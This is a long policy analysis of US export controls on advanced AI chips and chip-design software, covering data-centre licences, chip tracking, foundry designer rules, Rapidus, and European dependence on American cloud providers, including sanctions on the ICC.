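A Singaporean company building a data centre next to Amazon's has to apply for a US licence to buy the same chips that Amazon can simply order. The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* calls the result a two-tier environment. Waiting for a licence puts the company at a disadvantage even if BIS approves every application. At the rate of chip improvement that CSIS uses, a six-month delay lowers a chip's speed relative to the newest chips by about 17%.

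Other parts of the rule restrict which chip designers a foundry may serve.

### A licence for chips already installed

The rule's other main control applies to data centres worldwide, including those in Poland, Britain and Japan. Suppliers need a licence to send chips to any data centre that they know gives, or will give, companies from China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo access to more than 12 million units of TPP. That equals about 760 H100s, at 15,800 units each. TechCrunch's estimate, relayed by The Vanguard USA (2026), was about 750.

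That is a small cluster, less than half the 1,699 chips that the Diffusion Rule would have allowed in a small order. About 200 GB300s would reach it, and Nvidia sells those in racks of 72, so three racks are enough. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that, unlike the country licences, this control has no exemption for data centres run by American companies.

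The duty also follows chips after delivery. Suppose a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, imported 2,000 H100s lawfully in 2025 and rented them to a Japanese carmaker. In 2027 the carmaker leaves and a Chinese company's subsidiary wants 800 of them:

$$800 \times 15{,}800 = 12.6 \text{ million TPP}$$

The operator needs permission from BIS before it lets the new customer use the chips, even though no chip has moved and the operator may never have dealt with BIS. BIS treats the change of use as a "transfer (in-country)", a term its rules normally apply to goods that change hands within a country. If the customer used only 700 chips, the total would be about 11.1 million and the operator would not need a licence under this provision.

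Splitting the order between sites wouldn't avoid the licence requirement, because BIS adds up capacity across data centres that share work. For example, 700 chips in Johor and 100 at a linked site in Thailand count as 800. The control also covers indirect access, such as when a Singaporean start-up rents the chips to train a model for a Chinese company. Because the rule also depends on a customer's ultimate parent, an operator could need a licence without signing a new contract if a Chinese company bought the carmaker it serves.

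Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that suppliers must obtain information on how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone in China owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't provide this information, the rule presumes that the supplier knew of the forbidden use. Operators that want American chips will therefore have to give their suppliers customer information that some will regard as a trade secret.

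The only exception is for "commercial recommender systems", which rank products or posts for users of a shop or social network. A system that generates text, images or software does not qualify.

Data centres that were already serving such customers on a significant scale have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. Otherwise they risk restrictions on future supplies.

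WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the legal authority for all of this. BIS had previously advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. It also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it power over such services, but Congress has not passed it. BIS would not need that bill if the courts accepted its argument that a new customer amounts to a transfer of the chips. Congress may settle the question first. The AI Overwatch Act, one of the bills attached to the annual defence package in December, contains provisions on remote access, according to Eastland.

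### The evidence on smuggling and rental

The American case rests on two problems, one of which is smuggling. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China. In a case from November 2025, it accused three Chinese nationals of sending chips there through countries such as Thailand and Malaysia. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* describes both cases and a congressional committee's finding that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had used restricted Nvidia chips. The two cases are accusations, and the finding comes from a committee that favours tighter controls.

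Until November, data centres in South-East Asia could generally sell computing time on advanced chips legally to companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, which could not import the same chips into China. BIS had warned in May 2025 that suppliers might need a licence if they knew that a model would have military-intelligence or weapons uses, but the warning did not affect most commercial work. CSIS expected ByteDance to lease 628 megawatts of data-centre capacity in Malaysia by 2027. An H100 uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts once its server and cooling are included, so the new threshold corresponds to about one megawatt. Even if only a small part of ByteDance's capacity held advanced chips, it would be far above the limit.

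If the US wants to limit the computing power available to Chinese AI developers, it makes little sense to ban sales of a chip to them but let them rent it in a nearby country. The rental evidence supports the data-centre control more directly than it supports licences for whole countries, because the country rule also covers buyers who don't rent out chips. A Singaporean hospital group, for example, needs a licence to buy 500 chips for its own use.

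BIS responds that a buyer's stated purpose may be false. In late November, Singapore was still investigating Megaspeed over suspected false declarations about servers. The Singapore-based company had bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for data centres across the region.

Sales figures may make Singapore look worse than it is. Nvidia booked 22% of its revenue there in 2025, but only 1% of its chips were in use there, according to The Straits Times' *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong says most chips recorded as sales to Singapore never enter the country, because buyers have them shipped directly elsewhere. This is common, and the gap between the two figures doesn't show that anyone smuggled the chips, nor does it show where they went.

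### Who controls a chip after delivery

Once an AI chip is in a foreign data centre, the operator can switch it off, the customer decides what to run on it, and the host government can send inspectors. The United States can forbid certain uses, but its officials cannot enter a data centre in Singapore, for example, without the host government's cooperation or a threat that makes the operator comply. Their main threat is to cut off the supply of new chips, which works only while the operator wants more.

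Singapore has cooperated with the US. BIS checked goods and documents at Megaspeed in June 2025, and Wong has offered to arrange more such visits. He also said that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, but will punish companies that use the country to get around them or that break its own laws. Singapore has had more trouble getting help from the American side. Its digital minister, Josephine Teo, said investigators got very little information from the American server maker Supermicro and told US officials about the difficulty (CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions*).

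The Chip Security Act would give Washington another source of information. Eastland reports that the bill directs the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Like the MATCH Act, it was due to go into the annual defence package with few changes, but Congress had not passed the package or released its text by 4 December 2026. Until the text is released, the best guide to the details is the version the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March.

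That version leaves the method to the Commerce Department. Its definition, which Rehman (2026) quotes in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, includes software, firmware, hardware and physical measures such as periodic audits at the buyer's site. The department would have up to a year after the bill became law to impose the requirement. Rehman objects that a data centre expecting a periodic audit could move incriminating items off-site before the auditors arrived, and argues for inspections at random or with very little notice. The definition she quotes would not prevent the department from choosing such inspections.

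The most demanding option uses signals. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the server measures how long this takes. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the signal has to go both ways, so the chip's distance $d$ can be no more than

$$d \leq \frac{200 \times t}{2}$$

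where $t$ is the delay in milliseconds and $d$ is in kilometres. A reply within one millisecond means the chip is at most about 100 kilometres away. Slow equipment and indirect cables can make it look farther away than it is, but a smuggler can't make the signal travel faster than light does in the cable. A radio link through the air would be up to half as fast again, so a cautious inspector might allow 150 kilometres.

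The method gives only a chip's maximum distance from a server. A chip that replies to a server in central Singapore within a millisecond might be in Singapore, in Johor or on the Indonesian island of Batam. It would not be in mainland China, which is nearly 2,000 kilometres away at its nearest point. Even a 15-millisecond reply through fibre would rule that out. Location checks therefore address the American concern about smuggling to China better than they enforce a licence that depends on which side of the Johor Strait a chip is on. They also don't identify the customer, so a chip in Johor rented to ByteDance would pass them.

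The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). His account is easier to believe because Nvidia announced on 30 November that it would require specialist AI chip rental companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report processors' locations for US government audits.

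Nvidia has opposed remote shut-off more firmly. Its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in August 2025 that its chips had no kill switches or backdoors and should not have them, because hackers and hostile governments could exploit them. The March text provides for a way to verify a chip's location, which doesn't require a way to disable it. It would also have the Commerce Department study additional safeguards against misuse and theft, so a later rule could go further.

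A remote shut-off switch would affect a partner government far more than tracking. Tracking lets Washington see where the country's computing power is, and perhaps roughly how much there is. A switch would let Washington stop hospitals, banks or military planners from using chips they had paid for. An operator cut off from new supplies today can keep running its existing chips, which gives it months or years to adjust. A switch would remove that time, so partners would have reason to object even if they trusted the current administration never to use it.

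### Building data centres under changing rules

A company that began planning a data centre in Malaysia in January 2025 had to allow for a national cap on chips. Four months later it could order any number of chips, but by the time the building might have been ready, it needed a licence to buy them. The country has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told operators to comply with the new rule but said he did not know how it would affect their financing.

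An invented example shows why lenders might worry. A building with power and cooling costs $200 million and is worth little without chips. If the chips arrive, the business earns $300 million after paying for them, so the owner gains $100 million overall. If $r$ is the chance that BIS refuses the licence, the project is worth building only when

$$(1-r) \times 300 > 200, \quad \text{or} \quad r < \frac{1}{3}$$

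A local company that sees a 40% chance of being refused a licence will not build a data centre. An American company with an exemption does not face that risk and can build on the same land. The rule could therefore leave Malaysia with as many chips as before but more of them American-owned, even if BIS later approved every application.

American policy towards China has been no steadier. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some chips bound for China from presumed refusal to case-by-case review. The November rule keeps case-by-case review for some less powerful chips, and Singaporean companies now have to meet the same standard. Nvidia has since stopped selling the H200, the best chip it had permission to ship to China, and the AI Overwatch Act would block sales of better chips for at least 18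 months.

BIS's announcement described the November rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale reads as a sign of disagreement between agencies. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, two months after the rule took effect, so BIS may still change it.

Washington had reason to change the rules, because Chinese companies adapt to each control and a rule that never changed would soon have gaps. But BIS could reduce the uncertainty, for example by promising that chips imported under one set of rules will keep the same terms for a fixed number of years. At present, the terms can change after the chips are installed.

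Singapore has asked for clarity and offered inspections in return. On 17 November Teo discussed "consistent and clear rules" with Jeffrey Kessler, the American official responsible for export controls, and the two governments agreed to work on practical arrangements for continued access, according to CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements*. The statement contained no mention of an exemption. Singapore can offer useful information because it already tracks how data centres on its territory use their advanced chips, but it has no comparable supply of its own to withhold.

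## Chip-design software, licensed designs and approved designers

Chip-design software and know-how can be a strong chokepoint because chip designers need new software, files and advice for each new manufacturing process. They are harder to stop at a border than a lithography machine, since software can be downloaded and engineers can take home what they know about a factory process. American law covers much of the supply of this software, files and advice, including software from a German-owned business. Since January 2025, US rules have also affected whose designs a foundry may turn into chips.

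### Why a copied program is not enough

Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA typically license their design software for a few years at a time, and the programs check for a valid electronic key before they run. BIS clarified in its December 2024 rule that US export controls cover certain keys as well as the software (BIS 2025).

A pirate can remove the license-key check from chip-design software, but the software also needs files from the foundry. These files, called a process design kit, describe how the foundry's transistors behave and how closely its machines can place wires. The foundry writes the kit for particular versions of particular programs and revises it as the process changes. An old copy of the software may work for years with an established process, but it will lack the features and matching files for a new one.

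Mistakes are also expensive. Suppose each attempt at manufacturing a chip costs $C$ and fails with probability $f$. If the designer keeps trying until a chip works, the expected cost is

$$\frac{C}{1-f}$$

In a hypothetical case, each attempt costs $30 million and takes four months. If each attempt has a 10% chance of failure, the designer can expect to spend about $33 million to succeed. If outdated software raises the chance of failure to 50%, the designer can expect to spend $60 million and eight months.

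Manufacturing skill takes the longest to replace. A modern process has hundreds of steps, and the written instructions leave out much of what engineers have learned about adjusting each step. Even TSMC, which had the instructions and experienced staff, was slow to start production in Arizona.

### The software halt of May 2025

On 23 May 2025 BIS told Cadence that it needed a licence to supply design software to customers in China. Synopsys received its letter on 29 May, and the order also bound Siemens EDA. Synopsys withdrew its financial forecasts and told its staff in China to stop sales and services. On 2 July, 40 days after notifying Cadence, BIS cancelled the restrictions with immediate effect.

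BIS can impose a licence requirement on a company by informing it, without publishing a rule or asking for comments. The cancellation was equally quick and followed a trade truce in which China agreed to release more rare earths.

Siemens EDA was formerly Mentor Graphics, an Oregon company that Siemens of Germany bought in 2017. Its software is still largely developed in the United States, so it falls under US jurisdiction as a US-origin product, whoever owns the company. The German government did not issue the order and had no power to lift it. ASML has a similar problem with its light-source factory in San Diego.

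The halt was probably too short to do lasting damage. Customers could generally keep using software they had already installed until their license keys expired, and chips already in production did not need it. A longer halt would have been more serious, because designers would have started to miss out on new manufacturing processes.

Washington would have much less reason to send such a letter about customers in Japan or Germany, which, unlike China, are allies, and doing so would cost the software companies more of their sales. But China could offer rare earths in exchange for the software, and few allies could threaten an equally damaging cut-off. The threat to China also returned quickly, in October 2025, when President Trump announced controls on "any and all critical software". He dropped the plan after another truce.

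### Rapidus and its foreign partners

Japan is trying to build an advanced foundry almost from nothing. Eight companies, including Toyota, Sony and SoftBank, founded Rapidus in 2022 to make 2-nanometre chips in Chitose, Hokkaido. Japanese companies were then making logic chips several generations older, so Rapidus had to get its manufacturing process from abroad.

Rapidus got its transistor technology from IBM, which demonstrated a 2-nanometre chip in Albany, New York, in 2021. In these transistors, the gate that switches the current surrounds thin sheets of silicon, which reduces leakage. Rapidus sent about 150 engineers to Albany to develop the process with IBM's staff. But IBM gave up its chip factories in 2015 and has never used this process for volume production, so Rapidus has to learn for itself how to make a high share of its chips work.

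Rapidus gets help with EUV lithography from imec in Belgium, as well as access to imec's research on later processes. ASML delivered Rapidus's first EUV machine to Chitose in December 2024. Rapidus also has agreements with Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens so that customers can design chips for its process with those companies' software.

| Partner | Main contribution | Probable effect if it withdrew |
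|---|---|---|
| IBM (United States) | transistor design, process development, training | trial production could continue for a time, with less help on faults and later processes |
| imec (Belgium) | lithography expertise and research | little immediate effect, slower progress later |
| ASML (Netherlands) | EUV machines and servicing | existing machines would run until they needed parts or engineers, with no expansion |
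| Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA | design software matched to the process | customers would struggle to finish new designs |

These are estimates. The effect of an IBM withdrawal would depend partly on the contract. Japanese engineers would keep what they had learned in Albany, but Rapidus might still need IBM's patents and permission to use its technology. A US government order could be worse than a commercial dispute because it could stop IBM and all three software businesses at once.

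Losing the chip-design software would hurt Rapidus's customers first. The factory could still process test wafers, but it would soon run out of work without new designs to manufacture. Japanese software developers could replace some of the programs, but they would need years to match and test a complete set.

The Japanese government has carried most of the financial risk of Rapidus. The founding companies invested ¥7.3 billion, while government support reached about ¥1.7 trillion in 2025. In November that year, METI announced plans to raise the total to about ¥2.9 trillion by March 2028. The money has paid for the factory, its machines and development work. The government also planned to hold shares in Rapidus, including one with a veto over important decisions. These shares would help it block a foreign takeover but would not give Japan control over the partners' technology.

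In July 2025 Rapidus announced that its first trial transistors worked. It planned to start volume production in the half-year starting in October 2027. On that schedule, it was still about a year from commercial production in late 2026, while TSMC had been making 2-nanometre chips in volume since late 2025. If Rapidus succeeds, Japan will depend less on factories in Taiwan, but it will still need American software and Dutch machines.

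### The foundry's new presumption

Rapidus chose its software suppliers, but it will not be free to choose its customers for advanced AI chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that a Chinese company can rent or smuggle such chips, or design its own and have a foreign foundry make them. Huawei used a front company called Sophgo to obtain millions of processor dies, or unpackaged chips, from the foreign foundry TSMC in 2023 and 2024, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2026).

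In 2023, BIS warned foundries to look closely at designs with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors. It later found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed its performance limits. Some contracts barred foundries from examining a customer's confidential design files, and a customer could have an outside packager join several dies into a more powerful chip.

The January 2025 rule therefore put the burden of proof on the foundry. It must presume that a logic chip made with a 16- or 14-nanometre process, or a newer one, is a restricted data-centre chip. The restricted class includes chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, which is less than a third of an H100's. ArentFox Schiff describes how a foundry or packager could overcome the presumption under the original rule:

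- An approved or authorised designer certifies that the chip is below the performance limits.
- The foundry packages the chip outside China and other embargoed destinations and certifies that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- An approved packaging company does the packaging and gives the same assurance.

A foundry can estimate the transistor count without reading the design. It multiplies each die's area by the transistor density of the process, then adds the dies in the package:

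$$N \approx \sum_i d_i \times A_i$$

where $d_i$ is the density and $A_i$ the area of die $i$. At 100 million transistors per square millimetre, a die of 250 square millimetres has about 25 billion and passes the test. Two of them in one package have 50 billion and fail. This is why the rule requires a trusted company to do the packaging.

### Approved and authorised designers

BIS lists approved designers by name. The first list had 33 companies, including Nvidia, Apple and Google's parent, Alphabet, but none from South Korea or Israel. If BAE Systems' American business counts as American, only seven had headquarters outside the United States: Infineon, MediaTek, Mitsubishi, Nokia, NXP, Realtek and Sony. A committee of US agencies considers applicants' compliance records, relationships with other companies and home countries' export controls, and it can suspend or revoke an approval.

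Authorised status was meant for companies BIS had not yet vetted. A designer could qualify if it had its headquarters in Taiwan or in a country in BIS group A:1 or A:5, which cover most US allies. Neither the designer nor its parent company could be located in China or another embargoed destination. The designer also had to give the foundry information about itself and its chips, which the foundry would report to BIS every quarter. TSMC could therefore have to report to BIS which chips it had made for a Japanese start-up and how many.

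This easier status is temporary. Under the original rule, designers had to apply for approved status to remain authorised after 13 April 2026, and applying kept them authorised for only 180 days. In *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026), BIS moved this deadline to 31 December and estimated that the extra time would lead to 20 more approved designers. A company that applies on the last day would lose its authorised status at the end of June 2027 unless BIS had approved it by then.

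For much of this period, it was unclear whether the rule had any force. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren argued that the foundry rule contained no licence requirement and relied on the worldwide one in the AI Diffusion Rule. She wrote that when BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it left foundries free to supply unvetted designers outside China. In another letter, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee, called the position ambiguous and said that many companies still treated the requirement as binding. Neither letter identified a shipment that had reached China through this gap after May 2025.

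Moolenaar suggested that BIS either confirm that the old requirement still applied or create a separate one for foundries, and in November 2026 BIS created a separate one. Foundries and packagers now need a licence to send a restricted data-centre chip anywhere in the world if its designer is neither approved nor authorised, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). BIS also barred designers from using the two transistor-count routes if they are located in certain countries or have a parent headquartered in one.

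| Designer | January 2025 rule | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved company, such as Nvidia | can certify its own chips | same |
| Unlisted company in Japan or the Netherlands | can certify its own chips if authorised | same, but must apply for approval after 31 December |
| Unlisted company in Singapore or Malaysia | foundry or approved packager can certify the transistor count | needs approved status to overcome the presumption |
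| Unlisted company in China | foundry or approved packager can certify the transistor count | cannot overcome the presumption |

The first effects went beyond AI chips. TSMC stopped some Chinese orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer had a US licence, which left most Chinese designers with 28- and 40-nanometre processes, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, relaying Nikkei Asia, reports that TSMC also held back several shipments to non-Chinese designers while it checked their status. Chips made with these processes go into phones, televisions and cars. TSMC has not confirmed the pause, according to The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026). It has reason to be cautious, because it could face a fine of $1 billion or more in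 a US investigation, according to a 2025 Reuters report cited in Warren's letter.

### Why Israel lost the easier route

Israel is a close US partner and a founding member of Pax Silica, but it does not belong to group A:1 or A:5. Group A:1 largely consists of members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which Israel has never joined. Israeli designers therefore cannot be authorised, and Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for any that BIS has not already approved.

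Suppose an Israeli start-up designs a networking chip with 20 billion transistors and performance well below the limits for AI chips. Under the January 2025 rule, TSMC could package the chip itself, certify the transistor count and ship it. The November rule removes that option for designers in several country groups, including D:4, a group of countries that raise missile-technology concerns, which includes Israel. Earlier AI chip rules exempted Israel from the D:4 restrictions because it also belongs to A:6, a friendlier group. If BIS applies the same exemption here, TSMC can still package, certify and ship the chip as before. If it does not, the start-up must get approved status or TSMC must get a licence.

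The exemption would not help if the start-up designed a powerful AI processor. The foundry cannot use a transistor count to show that such a chip is below the limits, so it needs a licence even to send the chip to Israel. Nvidia's partners plan to install more than 200,000 of its processors in Israel by 2030, according to WSJ's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips* (2026). Israel can import American AI chips in large numbers more easily than its start-ups can have competing chips made in Taiwan.

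The Sophgo case shows why BIS wants to know who is behind an order before a foundry fills it. But the country test is a crude way to find front companies, because it treats an established Israeli designer as a greater risk than a new company in an eligible country, even though BIS may have vetted neither. Israeli engineers who work for Nvidia or Apple come under their employer's approval, which gives Israeli start-ups a reason to sell themselves to a large American company.

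A designer's status can also change because of its government's actions. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) warns that countries tolerating evasion could be downgraded in the US export-control system. If BIS moved a country out of the eligible groups, all its unlisted designers could lose authorised status at once, including those that had followed every rule.

### What RISC-V can replace

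A designer may also need permission from the owner of an instruction set, the basic commands a processor can execute. Arm licenses its instruction set and finished processor designs. In 2022 the Financial Times reported that Arm would not sell its most powerful Neoverse designs to the Chinese company Alibaba because it expected the British and American governments to refuse export licences.

RISC-V is an open alternative to licensed instruction sets that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began developing in 2010. Anyone can use it without paying a royalty. Its governing body moved from the United States to Switzerland in 2020 because some members feared that political disputes could restrict their access. The move made it harder for one government to control the organisation, but American members remain subject to American law. In 2023 several lawmakers in Congress called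 for limits on American members' work with Chinese companies on RISC-V.

Those limits could slow new work on the standard, but the specification would remain available because companies around the world already have copies. At this layer, a copy is nearly all a company needs. A company cut off from Arm could hire engineers to design a RISC-V processor or license a finished design from another supplier. If it chose an American supplier, it would again depend on American law.

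Existing software is harder to replace. Programs compiled for Arm do not run directly on RISC-V, so developers have to translate, test and maintain them. Changing the general-purpose processor in an AI system that uses Nvidia chips also does not remove its dependence on Nvidia, because those chips do most of the calculations using Nvidia's own instructions and software.

The European Union is funding RISC-V processors and AI accelerators for supercomputers through DARE, a €240 million project that began in 2025. In Japan, Rapidus is working with the North American company Tenstorrent on an AI chip that uses RISC-V. Both projects can avoid an Arm licence, but they still need design software, a foundry and advanced machines. The foundry must apply the same presumption to a RISC-V chip as to any other, so using the open standard would not make it easier for an Israeli start-up to get access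 to TSMC.

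## European reliance on American cloud providers

Most European governments rent computing time, storage and software from cloud providers rather than buying AI processors or licensing chip designs. Most of these providers are American, though the machines may be in Frankfurt or Amsterdam. Until 2025, much of the European debate about this reliance concerned privacy. That year, American sanctions on officials of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague raised the worry that a customer could lose its service altogether.

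### Territory, operator and chips

*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) distinguishes three levels of control over AI computing: the country where a data centre is located, the nationality of the company that owns it, and the nationality of its AI chip supplier. The study covers nine cloud providers, three each from the United States, China and Europe, which together hold about 70% of the world market.

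The nine providers had 132 cloud regions with AI chips, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. A region is a cluster of large, linked data centres. The EU had 27 of the 132 regions, the United States 26 and China 22. Europe looks well supplied by location, but the count gives a small region the same weight as a huge one. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the United States alone has 54% of the world's computing capacity.

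Europe looks weaker on ownership, since only a few of its countries, along with the United States and China, had AI computing at home run by a domestic company, although the study left out small local providers. Europe also has almost no chip suppliers of its own. Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*, a chart based on the study, shows domestic suppliers only in the United States and China.

European providers more than tripled their cloud revenue in Europe between 2017 and 2024, but the market grew sixfold, to €61 billion (Synergy Research Group, *European Cloud Providers' Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%*, 2025). Their share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has barely moved since. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold 70% of the market and run more than 140 very large data centres in Europe, according to Mobile Europe's *European cloud providers tread water in growing market*.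 *Chasing the AI Cloud in Europe* (Saari and Wu, 2026) still used the 70% and 15% figures in May 2026.

Those shares cover every kind of cloud service, and nobody publishes systematic figures for AI computing alone. The nearest substitute is Richardson and colleagues' sample of 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States, which ends in 2024. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but these made up 48% of the total value. Among projects with reported AI uses, the American share of value was at least 56% and could be as high as 81%, because the researchers could not identify an operator for a quarter of the value of these projects.

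The company that runs a data centre's servers matters more here than the building's owner, which may be a different company, because the operator can access the data and stop the service. Companies such as Equinix and Digital Realty lease out data centre space, and the largest cloud companies have contracted 70–75% of it. Europe's specialist AI clouds run their own servers, but Saari and Wu found that many of the largest ones rent out capacity to the American companies they are supposed to compete with. Most European specialist AI clouds have also borrowed against their AI chips, which generally come from Nvidia.

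A cloud operator can also come under foreign ownership while its servers stay in place. Solvinity, an Amsterdam company, runs the platform beneath DigiD, the login system that more than 16 million people use for Dutch tax, health and pension services. In November 2025, Kyndryl of New York agreed to buy Solvinity. The Dutch government blocked the purchase, partly because American authorities could have sought Solvinity's information through Kyndryl, according to Biometric Update's *Europe's digital sovereignty push meets US security law in Dutch Kyndryl decision*. Kyndryl challenged the decision, and in July 2026 a Rotterdam court refused to suspend it.

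### The International Criminal Court and Microsoft

On 6 February 2025 President Trump authorised sanctions over the International Criminal Court's efforts to investigate or prosecute Americans and citizens of allies, such as Israel, that do not accept its jurisdiction. The court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, was the first official listed. American companies may not provide services to a listed person, and violators risk fines or up to 20 years in prison.

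Quell (2025) reported in *Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal's work*, a May article for the Associated Press, that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Her sources were ICC staff, and Microsoft did not respond to her request for comment.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, later said the company's actions "did not in any way involve the cessation of services to the ...". A spokesperson told Politico in June that Microsoft had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of its sanctioned official. Digital Watch's *Microsoft allegedly blocked the email of the Chief Prosecutor* gives another version of Microsoft's account, in which the court itself moved Khan's email to Proton.

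Khan lost his Microsoft account, but the court as an institution kept its service. The disagreement is over whether Microsoft disconnected him or the court did so after talking to Microsoft. The answer matters for Microsoft's reputation, but in either case the sanctions made it risky for the company to keep serving him.

The International Criminal Court depended on American companies for more than email. Justice Info's *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC* describes the court's five-year, $2.5 million contract from 2022 with a Chicago company for evidence-review software, and its use of a Boston company's evidence store. On 31 October 2025 the court confirmed that it would replace Microsoft Office with openDesk, an open-source package from a company that Germany's interior ministry founded.

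By September 2026 the International Criminal Court was using openDesk and had paid staff months in advance in case of further sanctions, according to Nieuws.nl's *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft* (2026), citing the Financial Times. But openDesk is office software and doesn't replace an evidence system. The Russian technology site CNews reports that the court has set aside more than €1 million for 2027 to keep its systems running and finish moving to services outside American jurisdiction.

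On 9 October 2026 Washington sanctioned the International Criminal Court itself. According to National Law Review's *U.S. Sanctions the International Criminal Court Itself*, the Treasury issued four general licences, or standing permissions, at the same time. The broadest allows routine business to continue until 7 April 2027. Tulsa Today's *International Criminal Court Sanctions* (2026) reprints the State Department's explanation that this gives the court's member states time to address American concerns.

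General License 14 exempts business software, data storage and cloud services from the US sanctions on the International Criminal Court, and has no end date. It does not cover people sanctioned individually, so Microsoft may host the court's files but may not give Khan an account. In Cybernews' *US sanctions on the ICC strengthen the case for European tech sovereignty*, Peter Harrell of Georgetown University reads the exemption as an effort to avoid giving Europe's digital independence movement another argument. The Treasury can still withdraw the license, so the court's use of American cloud services depends on a permission it did not need before October.

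### Orders for data and bans on service

The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, creates a different risk by letting American authorities with a valid legal order require a provider under US jurisdiction to produce data it possesses or controls, even if the data is stored abroad. The law does not give them unrestricted access to foreign servers. But according to *Sovereign Compute*, by ciphertalk, Microsoft France told a French Senate hearing under oath in June 2025 that it could not guarantee to keep data stored in France from American authorities.

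A safeguard against orders to hand over customer data may do nothing about sanctions, and vice versa. Such an order leaves the service running, and the customer may not learn of it. Sanctions can end the service without anyone reading the customer's files.

| Safeguard | Against a US order for data | Against sanctions on the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre on European soil | little help if the operator is under US jurisdiction | little help, since the operator must still stop serving the customer |
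| Encryption keys held by the customer | strong for stored files, weaker during processing | none |
| Locally owned operator | no direct order, unless its US business brings it under US jurisdiction | can continue, but may lose American suppliers and banks |

If the customer alone holds the encryption key, the provider can hand over only encrypted data. This works well for archives and backups. AI is harder to protect because a model normally processes readable data, so the provider's machines must decrypt it first. Processors with protected memory reduce the exposure, but the customer must then trust the chip's designer, usually an American company. The key is useless to a customer locked out of its account unless it has kept a copy of the files elsewhere.

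A local operator gives more protection than an American one, but the case of Autistici/Inventati shows the limits. In August 2026 the State Department listed this Italian hosting collective as a terrorist group, accusing it of running digital infrastructure for violent far-left militants. PayPal suspended the collective's account, and the collective also lost its web domain and its account at an Italian bank. Within days it announced that it was closing.

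On 13 October Amsterdam police seized a server in response to an American request for legal assistance and supplied a copy of its contents. Dutch Cloud Community (2026), a trade association, objected that nobody seemed to have tested the request in court. Such a request goes through a European government, which can examine it first, whereas a CLOUD Act order goes straight to the company. How much protection this gives depends on how closely the European authorities examine the request.

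Sanctions can also deter European companies from helping a sanctioned customer. The United States can sanction them too for providing technological support, or penalise them if a payment passes through an American bank. CNews reports that the Dutch provider ProcoliX refused new contracts with the ICC, but the claim comes from an unnamed diplomat quoted by Russia's state news agency. The EU's Blocking Statute forbids European companies to comply with specified foreign sanctions. The EU could extend it to the sanctions on the ICC, but companies with American business would then have to break either EU or US law.

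### The cost of changing provider

Moving the data may be the simplest part of leaving a cloud provider. An archive of five petabytes takes about 46 days to copy over a line that carries 10 gigabits a second. Programs built around one provider's databases or AI tools are harder to move, because someone has to rewrite and test them. Staff also need retraining, and a government pays for two systems until the new one works.

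Three citizens sued to stop the Dutch government renewing its DigiD contract with Solvinity, which was due to expire on 6 August. They argued that a few months would be enough to move away from the company, but in May 2026 the government told a court in The Hague that a responsible move would take six to eight months. The judge allowed the renewal because leaving abruptly could have interrupted essential services, as Biometric Update's *Dutch court backs DigiD contract renewal amid U.S. CLOUD Act fears* reports.

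Even eight months may be optimistic, because the government's earlier move to Solvinity's platform ran a year late, according to Techzine's *Court rules Solvinity can keep maintaining Dutch digital identity platform*. If keeping an old system running costs €1 million a month, a seven-month overlap costs €7 million, and another year's delay raises that to €19 million.

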